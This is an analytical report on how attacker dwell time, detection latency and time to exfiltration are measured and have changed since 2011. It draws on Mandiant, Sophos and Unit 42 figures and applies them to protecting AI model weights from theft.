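# Attacker dwell time and whether intruders are detected before data theft is complete

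## The stages of a data theft and how each is timed

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first access to a network and the moment the victim learns of the intrusion. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google firm that investigates break-ins for clients and publishes statistics on them in its annual report, *M-Trends*. In *M-Trends 2024*, Kutscher (2024) defines dwell time as the period "from compromise to detection". Google Cloud (2022) defines it as "from compromise to discovery", which means the same thing. Neither definition takes account of whether or when data was stolen, so an intruder who copied everything on the first afternoon can have the same dwell time as one who never found anything worth taking.

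Exfiltration is the copying of data out of the victim's systems to a place the intruder controls. The US standards institute NIST defines it more broadly, as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system" (quoted in OpenSSF's *Exfiltration*, 2025). The originals stay where they were, so no missing files reveal the theft. A defender has to notice either the intruder's activity on the machines or the egress (the traffic leaving the network), and intruders try to disguise both. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues intruders' techniques, lists some of the usual precautions. Intruders compress and encrypt the data before sending it. They may send it through a cloud storage service that the victim's machines already use, split it into pieces small enough to stay under an alarm threshold, or send it only at certain hours.

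Most data thefts take many small items, such as customer records, contracts and emails, each of which is worth something by itself. Stealing an AI model means moving one very large set of files. These files contain the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which together encode what it can do. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect such files, expects their size to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. The model's architecture, the plan of the calculation that uses the weights, is so much smaller that an engineer could memorise it and take it without copying any files.

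A thief who has a model's weights avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. Running it requires computing power and the model's architecture, though RAND thinks the thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

### An invented theft

Suppose a company keeps a two-terabyte set of weights on an internal storage server, and an intruder can send 200 gigabytes an hour over the company's internet connection.

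| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mon 2 March, 09:00 | First access: the intruder logs in to one machine with a contractor's stolen password |
| Mon 2 March, 09:40 | The intruder moves onto a second machine |
| Tue 10 March, 14:00 | The intruder reaches the storage server |
| Wed 11 to Fri 13 March | Collection: the intruder copies the files to a machine with an internet connection and packages them |
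| Sat 14 March, 01:00 | First byte out |
| Sat 14 March, 11:00 | Last byte out |
| Sat 14 March, 13:00 | Alert: a monitoring tool flags an unusual volume of egress |
| Mon 16 March, 09:00 | Recognition: an analyst reads the alert and works out that someone is stealing the weights |
| Mon 16 March, 10:30 | Cut-off: an engineer blocks the connection, which has carried nothing for almost two days |

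Five intervals on this calendar matter for what follows.

| Interval | From | To | In this theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | First access | The victim learns of the intrusion | 14 days |
| Time to exfiltration | First access | Data theft begins, or investigators can confirm it, depending on the source | 11 days 16 hours |
| Transfer time | First byte of the stolen data out | Last byte out | 10 hours |
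| Detection latency | First byte of the target data out | A detector or person recognises the theft | 56 hours |
| Response delay | Recognition | Cut-off of the outgoing connection | 1 hour 30 minutes |

The dwell time of 14 days equals the median in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). It would have been shorter if the intruder had sent a ransom note on the Sunday. About one in seven victims in Mandiant's 2025 investigations learned of the intrusion from the intruder, which Mandiant calls adversary notification.

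Dwell time and detection latency end together in this example, but they do not always. If the analyst had found the intruder's tools on 12 March, dwell time would have been ten days and there would have been no detection latency, because none of the weights had left yet. Detection latency can also outlast dwell time, as when a company finds an intruder and closes the account but does not realise until much later that data was taken.

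Breakout time, another measure that often appears in the same news stories, runs from first access to the intruder's movement onto a second machine, which is 40 minutes here. CrowdStrike (2026), another security firm, reported an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 and a fastest case of 27 seconds. Breakout time matters to a defender who hopes to confine an intruder to one computer, but it doesn't show when the victim noticed the intrusion or whether any data left.

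Published response times need similar care, because many of them also start at first access. Mandiant's *Using Metrics to Mature Incident Response Capabilities* defines the response cycle as running from initial compromise to containment. By that definition, the invented company took more than 14 days to respond, although its response delay, counted from recognition, was an hour and a half.

The finer intervals are hard to find in public records. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, examined a public database of breaches that uses VERIS, a standard vocabulary for recording incidents. VERIS defines time to exfiltration as the time from initial compromise to when non-public data first left the victim. Of 1,795 incidents that involved hacking or malware, 150 had an exact time to discovery and five had an exact time to exfiltration. None of the timeline fields they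 describe records when the last data left, so the database can't be used to calculate how long a transfer took.

### An alert is not yet recognition

In the invented theft, the alert waits from Saturday lunchtime to Monday morning. Something similar happened at the US retailer Target in 2013. According to the Star Tribune's *Target data breach timeline* (2014), intruders first entered the network on 12 November, and security products from Symantec and FireEye detected malicious activity before the end of the month. The intruders began extracting card numbers on 2 December. Target learned of the theft from federal investigators on 12 December.

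In the 2013 Target breach, security alerts came before the thieves began transferring data out, but the breach was not recognized until ten days after the transfer began. Dwell time was 30 days. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), the thieves took the financial and personal information of as many as 110 million customers and moved it to a server in Eastern Europe.

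Recognition can be automatic. If the invented company had let its monitoring tool block the connection without human approval, the alert and recognition would both have occurred at 13:00 on Saturday. Detection latency would have been 44 hours shorter, but recognition would still have come two hours too late.

### The condition for stopping a theft

A defender who has not caught the intruder before the data starts to move can stop the theft only if

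detection latency + response delay < time from the first byte out to the last useful byte out.

The right-hand side is the detection deadline, the longest that recognition and response together can take and still cut the connection before enough data has left to be useful. In the example, the deadline is the full transfer time of ten hours if the thief needs every file, or eight hours if four fifths of the weights are enough. Recognition and response took the company 57.5 hours. How much of a model a thief needs is uncertain, since someone with money for further training might repair a gap.

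In 1999 the security writer Winn Schwartau proposed time-based security. In a later article he gives its rule as P > D + R, meaning that a system is secure if its protection holds for longer than detection and reaction take. In his worked example, a tool detects an attack in ten seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, getting that person to a place where they can act takes five, and fixing the problem takes two more, for a total of nine minutes and ten seconds. Schwartau admits that the five minutes are generous, and notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday.

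Schwartau then sets P to zero, because nobody can measure how long a firewall or a password will hold, and asks how much damage an intruder can do in nine minutes and ten seconds. At 200 gigabytes an hour, an intruder could copy about 30 gigabytes in that time, so the share stolen depends on the size of the data. If each of Target's 110 million records took up a hundred bytes, they would total 11 gigabytes and be gone in under four minutes. An intruder stealing a two-terabyte model would have only about 1.5% of it after nine minutes. For very large files, then, P is above zero and its minimum can be calculated, because the transfer takes at least as long as the file size divided by the connection speed.

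Farhang and Grossklags treat time to exfiltration as the protection time for data theft, so protection ends when the first non-public data leaves. That is a fair approximation for a password file, but it fits badly for a two-terabyte model, because a thief who has only the first gigabyte has very little.

Engineers who protect nuclear material use the same inequality. Aragon (2013) calls it the principle of timely detection in *Physical Protection System Design*, a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. After first detection, the response must take less time than the adversary still needs to finish the task. Aragon's timelines show that guards can arrive too late because the first alarm comes late, the barriers delay the thief too briefly, or the guards themselves are slow.

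All three have counterparts in a network. The invented company's main trouble was late recognition, though its connection also offered little delay. An egress cap, a limit on how much data may leave per unit of time, is the nearest thing to a thicker wall: at 100 gigabytes an hour the transfer would have taken 20 hours, and the deadline would have doubled. (Aragon starts the response clock at the first alarm, so the weekend during which the alert lay unread would count as slow response. In the terms above it belongs to detection latency. The moment of cut-off is the same either way.)

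Aragon also defines a critical detection point, the last point on the thief's path at which detection still leaves time to respond. For the invented company, with its 90-minute response delay, that point was just before 09:30 on the Saturday, assuming the thief needed all the data.

### One day, a hundred days and the median

In a faster version of this example, the intruder again enters at 09:00 on Monday 2 March, but finds the weights by noon, starts sending them at 13:00 and finishes at 23:00. An analyst recognises the theft at 09:00 on Tuesday. Dwell time is one day, which would be an excellent result for any company, but the thief has already had the complete model for ten hours. Real intruders can be faster still. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* mentions an intrusion in which data began to leave four minutes after first access.

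In another version, the intruder enters on the same Monday but waits until Wednesday 10 June to start the theft. The first byte leaves at 07:00 that day, an analyst recognises the theft at 09:00, and the connection is cut at 09:30. Dwell time is 100 days. Detection latency plus response delay is two and a half hours, in which 500 gigabytes leave, a quarter of the files. The company has prevented the theft unless a quarter of the files is enough to be useful. However, the intruder may have read much else during those 100 days, and for small and valuable documents the outcome could be far worse than in the one-day case.

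Published dwell times are usually medians, which adds a further difficulty. The median is the middle case when all the cases are put in order of length, so half are shorter and half longer. For five intrusions with dwell times of 1, 3, 14, 100 and 400 days, the median is 14 days. It would still be 14 if the longest had lasted ten years, or the two shortest an hour each. The mean, almost 104 days, depends on every case, but one very long intrusion can pull it far from anything typical, which is a good reason to prefer the median for describing an ordinary case.

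The median dwell time hides wide variation between intrusions. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a divergence between criminal groups that work for immediate impact and espionage groups that try to stay as long as they can. Mandiant reports an overall median of 14 days for the year, but its espionage cases had a median of 122 days, and intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor that intruders plant on network appliances, averaged 393 days.

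## What median dwell time counts and how it has changed since 2011

Mandiant's median counts only intrusions that clients hired Mandiant to investigate. Google Cloud's *Mandiant's M-Trends Report Reveals New Insights from Frontline Cyber Investigations* (2024) limits the figures to investigations of "targeted attack activity" during 2023, and *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) uses the same words for 2024. Google Cloud's statement doesn't define "targeted", but Mandiant's *M-Trends* for 2011 gives some idea of what the firm leaves out. That edition sorted attacks into four types and concentrated on criminal theft and economic espionage, with little about political hackers or nuisances such as spam.

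The year given for each median is the year Mandiant investigated the intrusions. If an intruder broke in during 2023 and Mandiant investigated in 2025, the full dwell time counts towards the 2025 median. Kutscher reports the caseload in hours of work, more than 450,000 for 2024 and 500,000 for 2025, which don't show how many intrusions each median is based on.

### Finding the first and last day

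Dwell time should start at first access, but investigators can only count from the earliest sign they find of the intruder. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018) therefore counts from the "first evidence of compromise". SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* accurately describes the initial intrusion as "assumed".

Investigators often have little evidence to work with. In its 2011 cases, Mandiant found malware on only 54% of the compromised machines. At one technology company with 30,000 computers, investigators identified 63 compromised machines, 12 of which held malware. They recognised another 12 from entries that remote desktop sessions had left in the Windows registry, ten from old malware preserved in a restore point (a snapshot that Windows keeps of its own files), and nine from scripts the intruders had left behind. Some intruders also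 change the timestamps on their files to match those of legitimate files around them, and some wipe the system logs.

Evidence is also lost because companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. Mandiant warns that this is too short to establish how the intruder got in when an intrusion has lasted as long as the BRICKSTORM cases. As early as 2011, Dark Reading's *An Advanced Persistent Threat Reality Check* reported that most victims of long-running targeted attacks discovered them so late that investigators couldn't trace the first infected machine. A speaker in Anvilogic's *Malware Trends, Credential Soup and Scream Therapy* says Mandiant could not determine the way in for 34% of incidents, apparently in 2024, but he also gets a well-known Mandiant figure for 2011 backwards, so the 34% may be unreliable. Investigators who don't know how an intruder got in may still have a good idea of when,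 but often they can establish neither.

Google Cloud's method statement contains no rule for cases where investigators cannot find when the intrusion began. Mandiant could leave such a case out or count it from the oldest surviving trace, and the choice can change the median. The five intrusions in the earlier example lasted 1, 3, 14, 100 and 400 days. If the evidence for the longest goes back only 90 days and investigators record it as 90, the median is still 14 days. If they drop the case, the median falls to 8.5. Evidence of the start is most likely to be missing for long intrusions, so gaps in the evidence tend to make the published median too low, if they affect it at all.

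It isn't always clear whose first access should count, because some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds by 2025, so in a typical hand-off the choice makes no difference to a figure in whole days. Stolen passwords are a harder case, because a thief may have taken one long before anyone used it. If dwell time is defined as presence in the network, the count should begin with the first login.

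The last day of dwell time, when the victim learns of the intrusion, is usually easier to establish than the first, but for 2011 it is somewhat uncertain. Mandiant presented that year's median with a question about the time to "Mandiant's involvement", but captioned it as the time "before detection". If the count ran until the client called Mandiant, the 2011 figure, which is the first in the series, is somewhat too high compared with the later ones.

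### The yearly medians

Mandiant charted the medians for 2011 to 2017 in *M-Trends 2018*. Those for 2018 to 2021 come from press accounts of later editions. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported the 2018 figure, and SecurityWeek reported the other three. The medians from 2022 on come directly from Mandiant, in Google Cloud's *Mandiant Unveils M-Trends 2023 Report* (2023) and the three editions that followed.

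| Year of investigation | Global median dwell time (days) | Change from previous year (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | |
| 2012 | 243 | −173 |
| 2013 | 229 | −14 |
| 2014 | 205 | −24 |
| 2015 | 146 | −59 |
| 2016 | 99 | −47 |
| 2017 | 101 | +2 |
| 2018 | 78 | −23 |
| 2019 | 56 | −22 |
| 2020 | 24 | −32 |
| 2021 | 21 | −3 |
| 2022 | 16 | −5 |
| 2023 | 10 | −6 |
| 2024 | 11 | +1 |
| 2025 | 14 | +3 |

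Mandiant's figure for 2017 covers October 2016 to September 2017, and its figure for 2020 covers October 2019 to September 2020. By 2023 Mandiant had switched to calendar years. *M-Trends 2018* gives the company's first dwell-time figure as 417 days in the text and 416 in the chart.

Mandiant's first published median was for 2011, but dwell times in its earlier cases also seem to have been very long. In January 2011 its founder, Kevin Mandia, told Dark Reading that of 120 organisations that had sought the firm's help over the previous 18 months, most had first been attacked two years earlier.

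The largest drop in days came between 2011 and 2012. In proportion, the largest came in 2020, when the median fell by 57%.

The median has risen three times, in 2017, 2024 and 2025, but some accounts mention only one rise. In promotional text for *M-Trends 2025*, Mandiant described the 2024 increase as the first since it launched *M-Trends* in 2010. This omits the 2017 rise from 99 to 101 days, which Mandiant had called essentially no change at the time. A year later, FIR Risk's *The Responder's Report* described the 2025 increase as the first since Mandiant began tracking dwell time in 2010, which omits both earlier rises. TechTarget (2024) dates the start of tracking to 2011 instead.

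### How widely the cases spread

Dwell times varied widely in 2017. Mandiant sorted that year's investigations into 18 bands by dwell time, from a week or less to more than 2,000 days, and no band held more than 13% of them. The longest case in the Asia-Pacific region lasted 2,085 days. In 2013, according to SecurityWeek, Mandiant encountered an intruder who had gone undetected for six years and three months.

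In 2024, 45.1% of intrusions were discovered within a week, according to Cybernexum's *M-Trends 2025*, a summary of Mandiant's report. In 2017 the share can't have been above 13%.

In 2025 the distribution shifted slightly back toward longer dwell times. Mandiant reports marginally fewer cases lasting a week or less and more lasting between one week and six months. It thinks this is probably due to the number of espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and try to keep them.

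The shift need not have involved many cases. If 45.1% of the 2024 cases ended within seven days and half within 11, about 5% ended on days 8 to 11. At that rate, roughly 54% would have ended within 14 days, compared with 50% in 2025. Moving about 4% of cases from under 14 days to over 14 would account for the whole rise in the median from 11 to 14 days. This calculation is rough and relies on Cybernexum's second-hand percentage, but it shows that a few more espionage clients could easily have raised the median even if nobody became worse at detection.

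### Why Sophos's median is so much lower

The British security firm Sophos also publishes a yearly study of intrusions. *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that the firm handled between November 2024 and October 2025, with a median dwell time of three days. Mandiant's median for nearly the same period was 14 days. Sophos measures from the start of an attack to its detection, which is close to Mandiant's definition, so most of the gap must come from differences between the two firms' cases.

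Sophos draws its cases from two services. Its incident response (IR) teams work much as Mandiant's do, investigating after a client calls for help. In its managed detection and response (MDR) service, Sophos staff already monitor the client's systems and act on what they see. MDR clients supplied 69% of the cases and had a median dwell time of two days. The median for IR cases was five days, so leaving out the MDR cases narrows the eleven-day gap between Sophos's and Mandiant's medians by only two days.

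The type of attack may explain more. Among Sophos's IR cases in 2024, the median was four days for ransomware, where the intruder normally wants the victim to know, and 11.5 days for other attacks (Sophos, 2025). Mandiant's median for ransomware that year was six days, according to Cybernexum, and its median for all cases was 11. Neither firm was necessarily monitoring these clients beforehand, and their ransomware medians differed by two days.

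A year later, Sophos's median for IR cases without ransomware had dropped to six days. Some of the drop may have come from Sophos starting to let clients hire its IR team by the hour. Sophos suspects this change is why cases of business email compromise, in which criminals exploit a hijacked work account, increased fourfold. Most of these small investigations concerned compromised Microsoft 365 accounts. A client who can pay for a few hours' work on one suspicious login will probably ask for help sooner, which would lower the median even if no client had become better at noticing intruders.

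Client size probably also affects the median dwell time. Sophos reports that 84% of the organisations in its data have fewer than 1,000 employees, and 56% have 250 or fewer. The three victims that Mandiant examined most closely in its 2011 report had about 6,000, 30,000 and more than 50,000 computers. An intruder has less to explore in a small network before encrypting the files and demanding money, which ends the dwell time. In Sophos's cases, the median time before an intruder targeted Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and permissions on a Windows network, was 3.4 hours. However, neither firm breaks down its headline median by client size, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of attack type.

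Sophos is more open than Mandiant about which cases it discards. It interviewed the lead investigators when data was unclear, and excluded cases they could not clarify or that might identify a client. The remaining cases are still incomplete, because many victims lacked logs and some firewalls kept them for only seven days by default, or even 24 hours. If a firewall log was the only record of an intruder's arrival, a three-week intrusion could easily look like one week.

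It is also unclear whether Sophos's latest median rose or fell. Sophos (2026) wrote in its press release that median dwell time had "declined to three days", and in the full report it described the figure as both stable and a decrease. But a year earlier, Sophos had announced a median of two days, down from four, and attributed that fall largely to adding MDR cases.

The published combined median rose from two days to three, although the incident response (IR) median fell by 29% to five days, which implies about seven days the year before. A combined median can rise even when both groups improve if the slower group makes up a larger share of cases, but Sophos does not give the shares in its 2025 release. It might also have revised the earlier figure after it bought Secureworks, another security firm, in February 2025 and added that firm's cases to its own. Sophos does not explain the discrepancy,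 so the supposed decrease is poor evidence that detection improved between the two reports.

### Intrusions missing from the figures

Neither firm has a sample of all intrusions. SecurityWeek noted of *M-Trends 2024* that Mandiant's statistics reflect what Mandiant sees and are not globally complete. The most important omission is intrusions that nobody has discovered. They have no measurable dwell time, so even a better sample of investigations could not include them.

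Suppose ten intrusions begin on the same day. The victims discover six of them, after 2, 5, 9, 13, 30 and 200 days, and never discover the other four. The median of the six discovered cases is 11 days, but the median of all ten is somewhere between 30 and 200 days. If the police then uncover one of the other four after 900 days, the published median rises from 11 days to 13, even though detection has improved.

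Similarly, the median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 days to 175 in 2017. Mandiant attributed the increase to national police forces, which had begun to notify more victims and were uncovering attacks that had begun long before. Stuart McKenzie, a Mandiant vice president quoted in Bisson (2018), called such discoveries "obviously a positive development" that nonetheless increased the dwell-time statistic. The median for Asia-Pacific rose even more that year, from 172 days to 498, while the median for the Americas fell from 99 days to 75.5 and the global median changed by two days.

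*M-Trends* also omits intrusions that companies handle themselves. A bank whose security staff remove an intruder within an hour has little reason to hire Mandiant, so the case never reaches the report. In 2018 Mandiant acknowledged that its position in the market probably skewed its figures towards victims who had heard about the intrusion from someone else, reasoning that a company that had failed to notice an intruder would be less confident of investigating alone. Sophos's monitoring service picks up some of the short cases that Mandiant is unlikely to see, which is another reason to expect a lower median from Sophos.

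Including the intrusions that companies handle alone would probably lower the published medians, and including the undiscovered ones would raise them. Nobody has the data to say which effect is larger, and the balance may change from year to year. When more of its clients began to find intrusions themselves, Mandiant took this as a possible sign that detection was improving everywhere, even at companies that had never hired it. The same figures could result if companies that were already good at detection had become more willing to call Mandiant.

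## Why the median fell and what the fall does not show

Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 14 in 2025. Defenders may have become faster at noticing intruders, or the mix of attacks may have shifted towards ransomware, where the ransom note ends the dwell time even if the victim was not looking for intruders.

A change in the mix of cases can lower the median even if victims notice spies no sooner. Suppose an investigator handles 100 cases in a year. Eighty are espionage cases, which victims take 100 days to notice, and 20 are ransomware cases, in which the ransom note arrives after five days. The median is 100 days. Some years later, 20 cases are espionage and 80 are ransomware, with the same detection times. The median is now five days, and the mean has fallen from 81 days to 24. Even a shift from 51 espionage cases to 49 would lower the median from 100 days to five.

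The median can also stay the same when detection improves. If victims in the later year noticed spies after 50 days instead of 100, the median would still be five days. Real dwell times overlap, so the published median changes more gradually than the one in this example. Researchers could test the explanations by following one kind of case over time or by comparing years in which ransomware made up a similar share of cases.

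### How much ransomware can explain

The best evidence for the change in mix comes from 2020, when the median fell from 56 days to 24. According to Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate*, ransomware's share of Mandiant's investigations rose from 14% to 25% that year. SecurityWeek's regional figures fit this well. In the Americas, where more than 27% of cases involved ransomware, the median fell from 60 days to 17. In Asia-Pacific, ransomware cases fell and the median rose from 54 days to 76. The median also rose in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so all of the global improvement came from the Americas.

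The increase in ransomware explains at most 21 days of the 32-day fall in the median. The median for cases without ransomware was 45 days in 2020, according to Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises*. Excluding every ransomware case therefore raises that year's median from 24 days to 45. If ransomware had stayed at 14% of cases, the median would have been between those two figures.

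In a press release carried by Medianet (2024), Mandiant also said that a rise in ransomware from 18% of incidents to 23% "likely" drove much of the fall in the median from 16 days to 10 in 2023. The median for ransomware cases fell too, from nine days to five, which led Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024) to remark that detection had improved because "the attacker helped a bit more".

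The arithmetic supports the blogger. In 2022, 42% of cases ended within a week and half within 16 days, so roughly 1% of cases ended on each day in between. Five percentage points of extra short cases could lower the median by five or six days if each one replaced a case of more than 16 days. Surely not all of them did, but ransomware could easily explain most of the fall. Google Cloud acknowledged ransomware's influence but still called the 2023 figure "a big win for defenders", which overstates what one year's median can show.

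In 2022, however, the overall median fell from 21 days to 16, even though two changes in ransomware should have pushed it up. Ransomware's share of cases dropped to 18%, from 23% in 2021 if GBHackers is right, and the median time to detect a ransomware case rose from about five days to nine.

Ransomware's share of cases hardly differed between 2019 (14%) and 2025 (13%), yet the median fell from 56 days to 14. Kutscher reports that in 2025 victims learned of 40.5% of the intrusions without ransomware within a week and 59.2% within 30 days. The median for those cases was therefore below 30 days, compared with 45 in 2020 and 36 in 2021. Of all 2025 cases, 41.5% ended within a week, and ransomware accounted for only about six of those percentage points.

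Most of the decline in days came before 2020, with the median falling by 360 days between 2011 and 2019. Even if every ransomware case in 2019 was short, removing them all would raise the median only to the original 57th percentile. In Kutscher's distribution for that year, 40.7% of cases ended within 30 days and 69.9% within six months, which puts the 57th percentile at roughly 100 days. On that estimate, ransomware accounts for fewer than 50 of the 360 days.

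### Who discovers the intruder

If defenders became faster, the improvement should appear among victims who found the intruder themselves. Mandiant reports that 52% of its clients did so in 2025, for example through a security alert or an observant employee. An outside body such as the police or a security company told another 34%, and the intruder told the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, 41% of victims found out for themselves, an outside body told 15%, and the intruder told 44%.

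Kutscher gives the share of self-discovered cases for every year since 2011 and separate medians since 2015. The right-hand column below includes victims who learned of the intrusion from a ransom note.

| Year | Victims who found the intruder themselves | Their median dwell time (days) | Median when someone else told the victim (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 47% | 56 | 320 |
| 2016 | 53% | 80 | 107 |
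| 2017 | 62% | 57.5 | 186 |
| 2018 | 59% | 50.5 | 184 |
| 2019 | 47% | 30 | 141 |
| 2020 | 59% | 12 | 73 |
| 2021 | 53% | 18 | 28 |
| 2022 | 37% | 13 | 19 |
| 2023 | 46% | 9 | 13 |
| 2024 | 43% | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 52% | 9 | 25 |

In 2011 only 6% of victims found the intruder themselves. The share rose to 37% in 2012, the year of the largest drop in the overall median, and reached 47% in 2015. Since then it has gone up and down without a clear trend. Victims were not much more likely to find the intruder themselves in 2025 than in 2015, but those who did took nine days instead of 56.

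Ransomware doesn't explain the nine-day median for intrusions that victims discovered themselves in 2025. The ransomware cases among them had a median of 12 days, so leaving those cases out could not raise the overall figure above nine. This is the best evidence in Mandiant's data that defenders did become faster, although intruders may also have become easier to notice. Mandiant executive Stuart McKenzie attributed the 2022 fall to both better defenders and more brazen attackers in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Intrusion Detection Time at an All-Time Low*.

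Some of the fall is due to people outside the victim's organisation detecting intrusions. According to Communications Today, the median in Asia-Pacific fell from 76 days to 21 in 2021, and third parties identified 76% of the region's intrusions that year. A year earlier, most victims there had found the intruder themselves, so companies in the region relied more on outsiders even as dwell time fell.

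Police and security companies were no slower to warn victims in 2025 than in 2024, at least by the median, although the last column of the table jumps from 11 days to 25. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) separates notifications from outside bodies, which had a median of 26 days in 2024, from those sent by intruders, which had a median of five. The corresponding figures for 2025 were 26 and seven.

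Instead, the spread of times before intruders notified their victims may have changed. For the combined median to reach 25 days, about half of the victims who heard from the intruder in 2025 must have done so more than 25 days after the break-in. This is a rough inference from rounded percentages, but it fits what Mandiant saw that year. In one campaign, criminals broke into companies' Oracle business software in August and sent their extortion emails in September. Intruders who steal data without encrypting anything can choose to wait before revealing themselves.

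### Fewer spies in the caseload

The mix of cases may also have shifted away from espionage, which would lower the median even without any ransomware. In 2011 Mandiant concentrated on economic espionage and criminal theft, while its later clients included many victims of quicker crimes. Of the groups it encountered in 2025, 41% sought money and 16% were spies, and Mandiant could not determine the aim of another 37%. These figures are shares of groups, not of cases.

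The espionage median for 2025 gives a rough limit on how much of the fall this broader change could explain. If every case in 2011 was espionage, the espionage median fell from 416 days to 122, and the change of mix accounts for the remaining drop to 14. The mix then explains 108 of the 402 days, or about a quarter of the fall. In proportional terms it explains more than half, because the median fell by a factor of about 3.4 within espionage and by a further factor of almost nine through the change of mix. If the 2011 caseload also contained shorter criminal cases, the espionage median for that year was above 416 days and fell even further. If criminals stayed longer than spies in 2011, the estimate overstates the fall in the espionage median.

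The spread of ransomware probably explains a large part of the falls in 2020 and 2023, but little of the whole decline. Faster discovery, by victims and by those who warn them, probably explains most of the overall drop. Without espionage medians for the earlier years, it is impossible to tell how much of the rest is due to a caseload with fewer espionage cases. For espionage, a better estimate of the improvement is roughly from 416 days to 122, rather than to 14.

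### Why some intruders last for months or years

Mandiant reports the same median, 122 days, for espionage and for North Korean IT workers. A few very long cases may have raised the BRICKSTORM average of 393 days, but that figure is particularly relevant to AI developers because of who the victims were. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) lists technology companies, online software providers and law firms in the United States as victims, and groups linked to China as the suspected attackers.

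They hid mainly on equipment that the victims could not monitor in the usual way. Companies watch their laptops and servers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what programs do and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Network appliances, such as the gateways through which staff connect from home, generally can't run it. Many of the hosts that run virtual machines, the simulated computers on which companies keep much of their work, can't run it either. Security teams often leave such equipment off their inventories and don't collect its logs centrally. An intruder who operates from an appliance can reach the rest of the network without installing anything on a monitored computer.

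The intruders also used valid credentials, which their malware had probably captured on the appliances. In several cases they logged in to the web page of an internal code store and downloaded whole repositories as ZIP files. In monitoring data, this looks much like an engineer fetching code. They also copied virtual machines that held passwords and read the copies' files without switching them on, so the security software inside never ran. In one log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, the intruder deleted the copy 28 minutes after requesting it.

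Short log retention helps such intruders stay. Yoder and colleagues never saw them use the same internet domain or malware sample against two victims, so a list of known bad addresses helps little, and defenders have to search their records for suspicious behaviour. If the intruder's only mistake was in the first month, a search in the sixth month will find nothing in the usual 90 days of logs. EDR software usually keeps its detailed activity records for only 7 to 30 days. Kutscher points out that even companies that keep logs for 360 days could not fully reconstruct an average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

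Missing records also make it harder to remove an intruder, because a company that doesn't know how the intruder got in can't be sure it has closed the way back. At one victim, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation began and set it to stay silent until a date months later.

Keeping logs for longer doesn't help if they lack the right detail. At one of Mandiant's clients, all the traffic from a compromised part of the network to the cloud appeared to come from a single IP address, so investigators could not tell which of it came from the machines they knew the intruder had used.

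### Which figure suits a theft of model weights

For a state that wants a model's weights, 122 days is a better starting estimate of dwell time than the overall median of 14 days. The overall median includes criminals who intend to reveal themselves and others who make little effort to hide. A state has no reason to send a ransom note, and it has good reason to keep its access if it also wants the next model. The BRICKSTORM average of 393 days comes from a narrower set of cases, but they are more similar to weight theft because they involve technology companies and the copying of source code. We can reasonably treat that average as an example of what a skilled group can achieve, but not as the normal result.

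Both figures suggest how long a capable spy might have to find the files and choose when to send them, not how long the theft itself takes. They leave out spies who have not been caught, so they may well be too low.

AI developers may monitor their systems better than the average victim does. A large developer can afford a capable security team, and it knows which machines hold its weights and who should be using them. It can also watch its appliances from outside, even if they can't run EDR software. Yoder and colleagues note that the addresses used to manage an appliance should rarely contact the internet except to fetch updates or send crash reports, so any other outbound traffic from them deserves investigation. Mandiant's caseload may also exaggerate the problem, since it leaves out the spies whom companies catch and remove on their own.

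These are good reasons to expect fewer than 122 days at a well-defended developer, but Mandiant's published figures don't show how many fewer. They don't separate AI developers from other technology companies, or espionage victims with good monitoring from those without. Some of the BRICKSTORM victims were technology companies, and the intruders avoided monitoring by working where the companies had none. A developer with the same gaps can't assume that a large security team will make up for them. Better monitoring doesn't make 14 days the right figure either, since that median is low partly because so many of the intruders it covers were not spies.

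## How soon after entry data begins to leave

Time to exfiltration runs from first access to the theft of data, but sources don't all use the same endpoint. VERIS measures to the moment the first non-public data leaves the victim. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) measures to "confirmed data theft", which could mean either when data first left, in cases where investigators confirmed a theft, or the earliest moment for which they have firm evidence. These would differ if an intruder sent out a small test file that left no trace, then a large archive a day later. Sophos gives a figure of 78.83 hours from the start of the attack but doesn't specify whether it runs to the first byte taken or the last.

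None of these definitions requires the stolen data to be what the intruder came for. Suppose the intruder in the invented theft had also copied a staff address list at 10:00 on the first morning. By the VERIS definition, the time to exfiltration would be one hour, even though the first byte of the weights left more than 11 days later. A published time to exfiltration may therefore be much shorter than the time before a thief's particular target begins to leave.

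### Unit 42's timings

A report by Unit 42, the incident response team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, draws on more than 750 cases from October 2024 to September 2025. The median time from entry to exfiltration was two days. In the fastest quarter of intrusions, attackers took 72 minutes or less, compared with 285 minutes or less a year earlier. Exfiltration took less than an hour in 22% of cases, up from 19%.

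Three quarters of the intrusions took longer than 72 minutes, and more than one in five took less than an hour. Press accounts often wrongly present 72 minutes as the typical time or as the single fastest case. Palo Alto Networks invites the second mistake when it writes of "the fastest attacks now exfiltrating data in roughly an hour".

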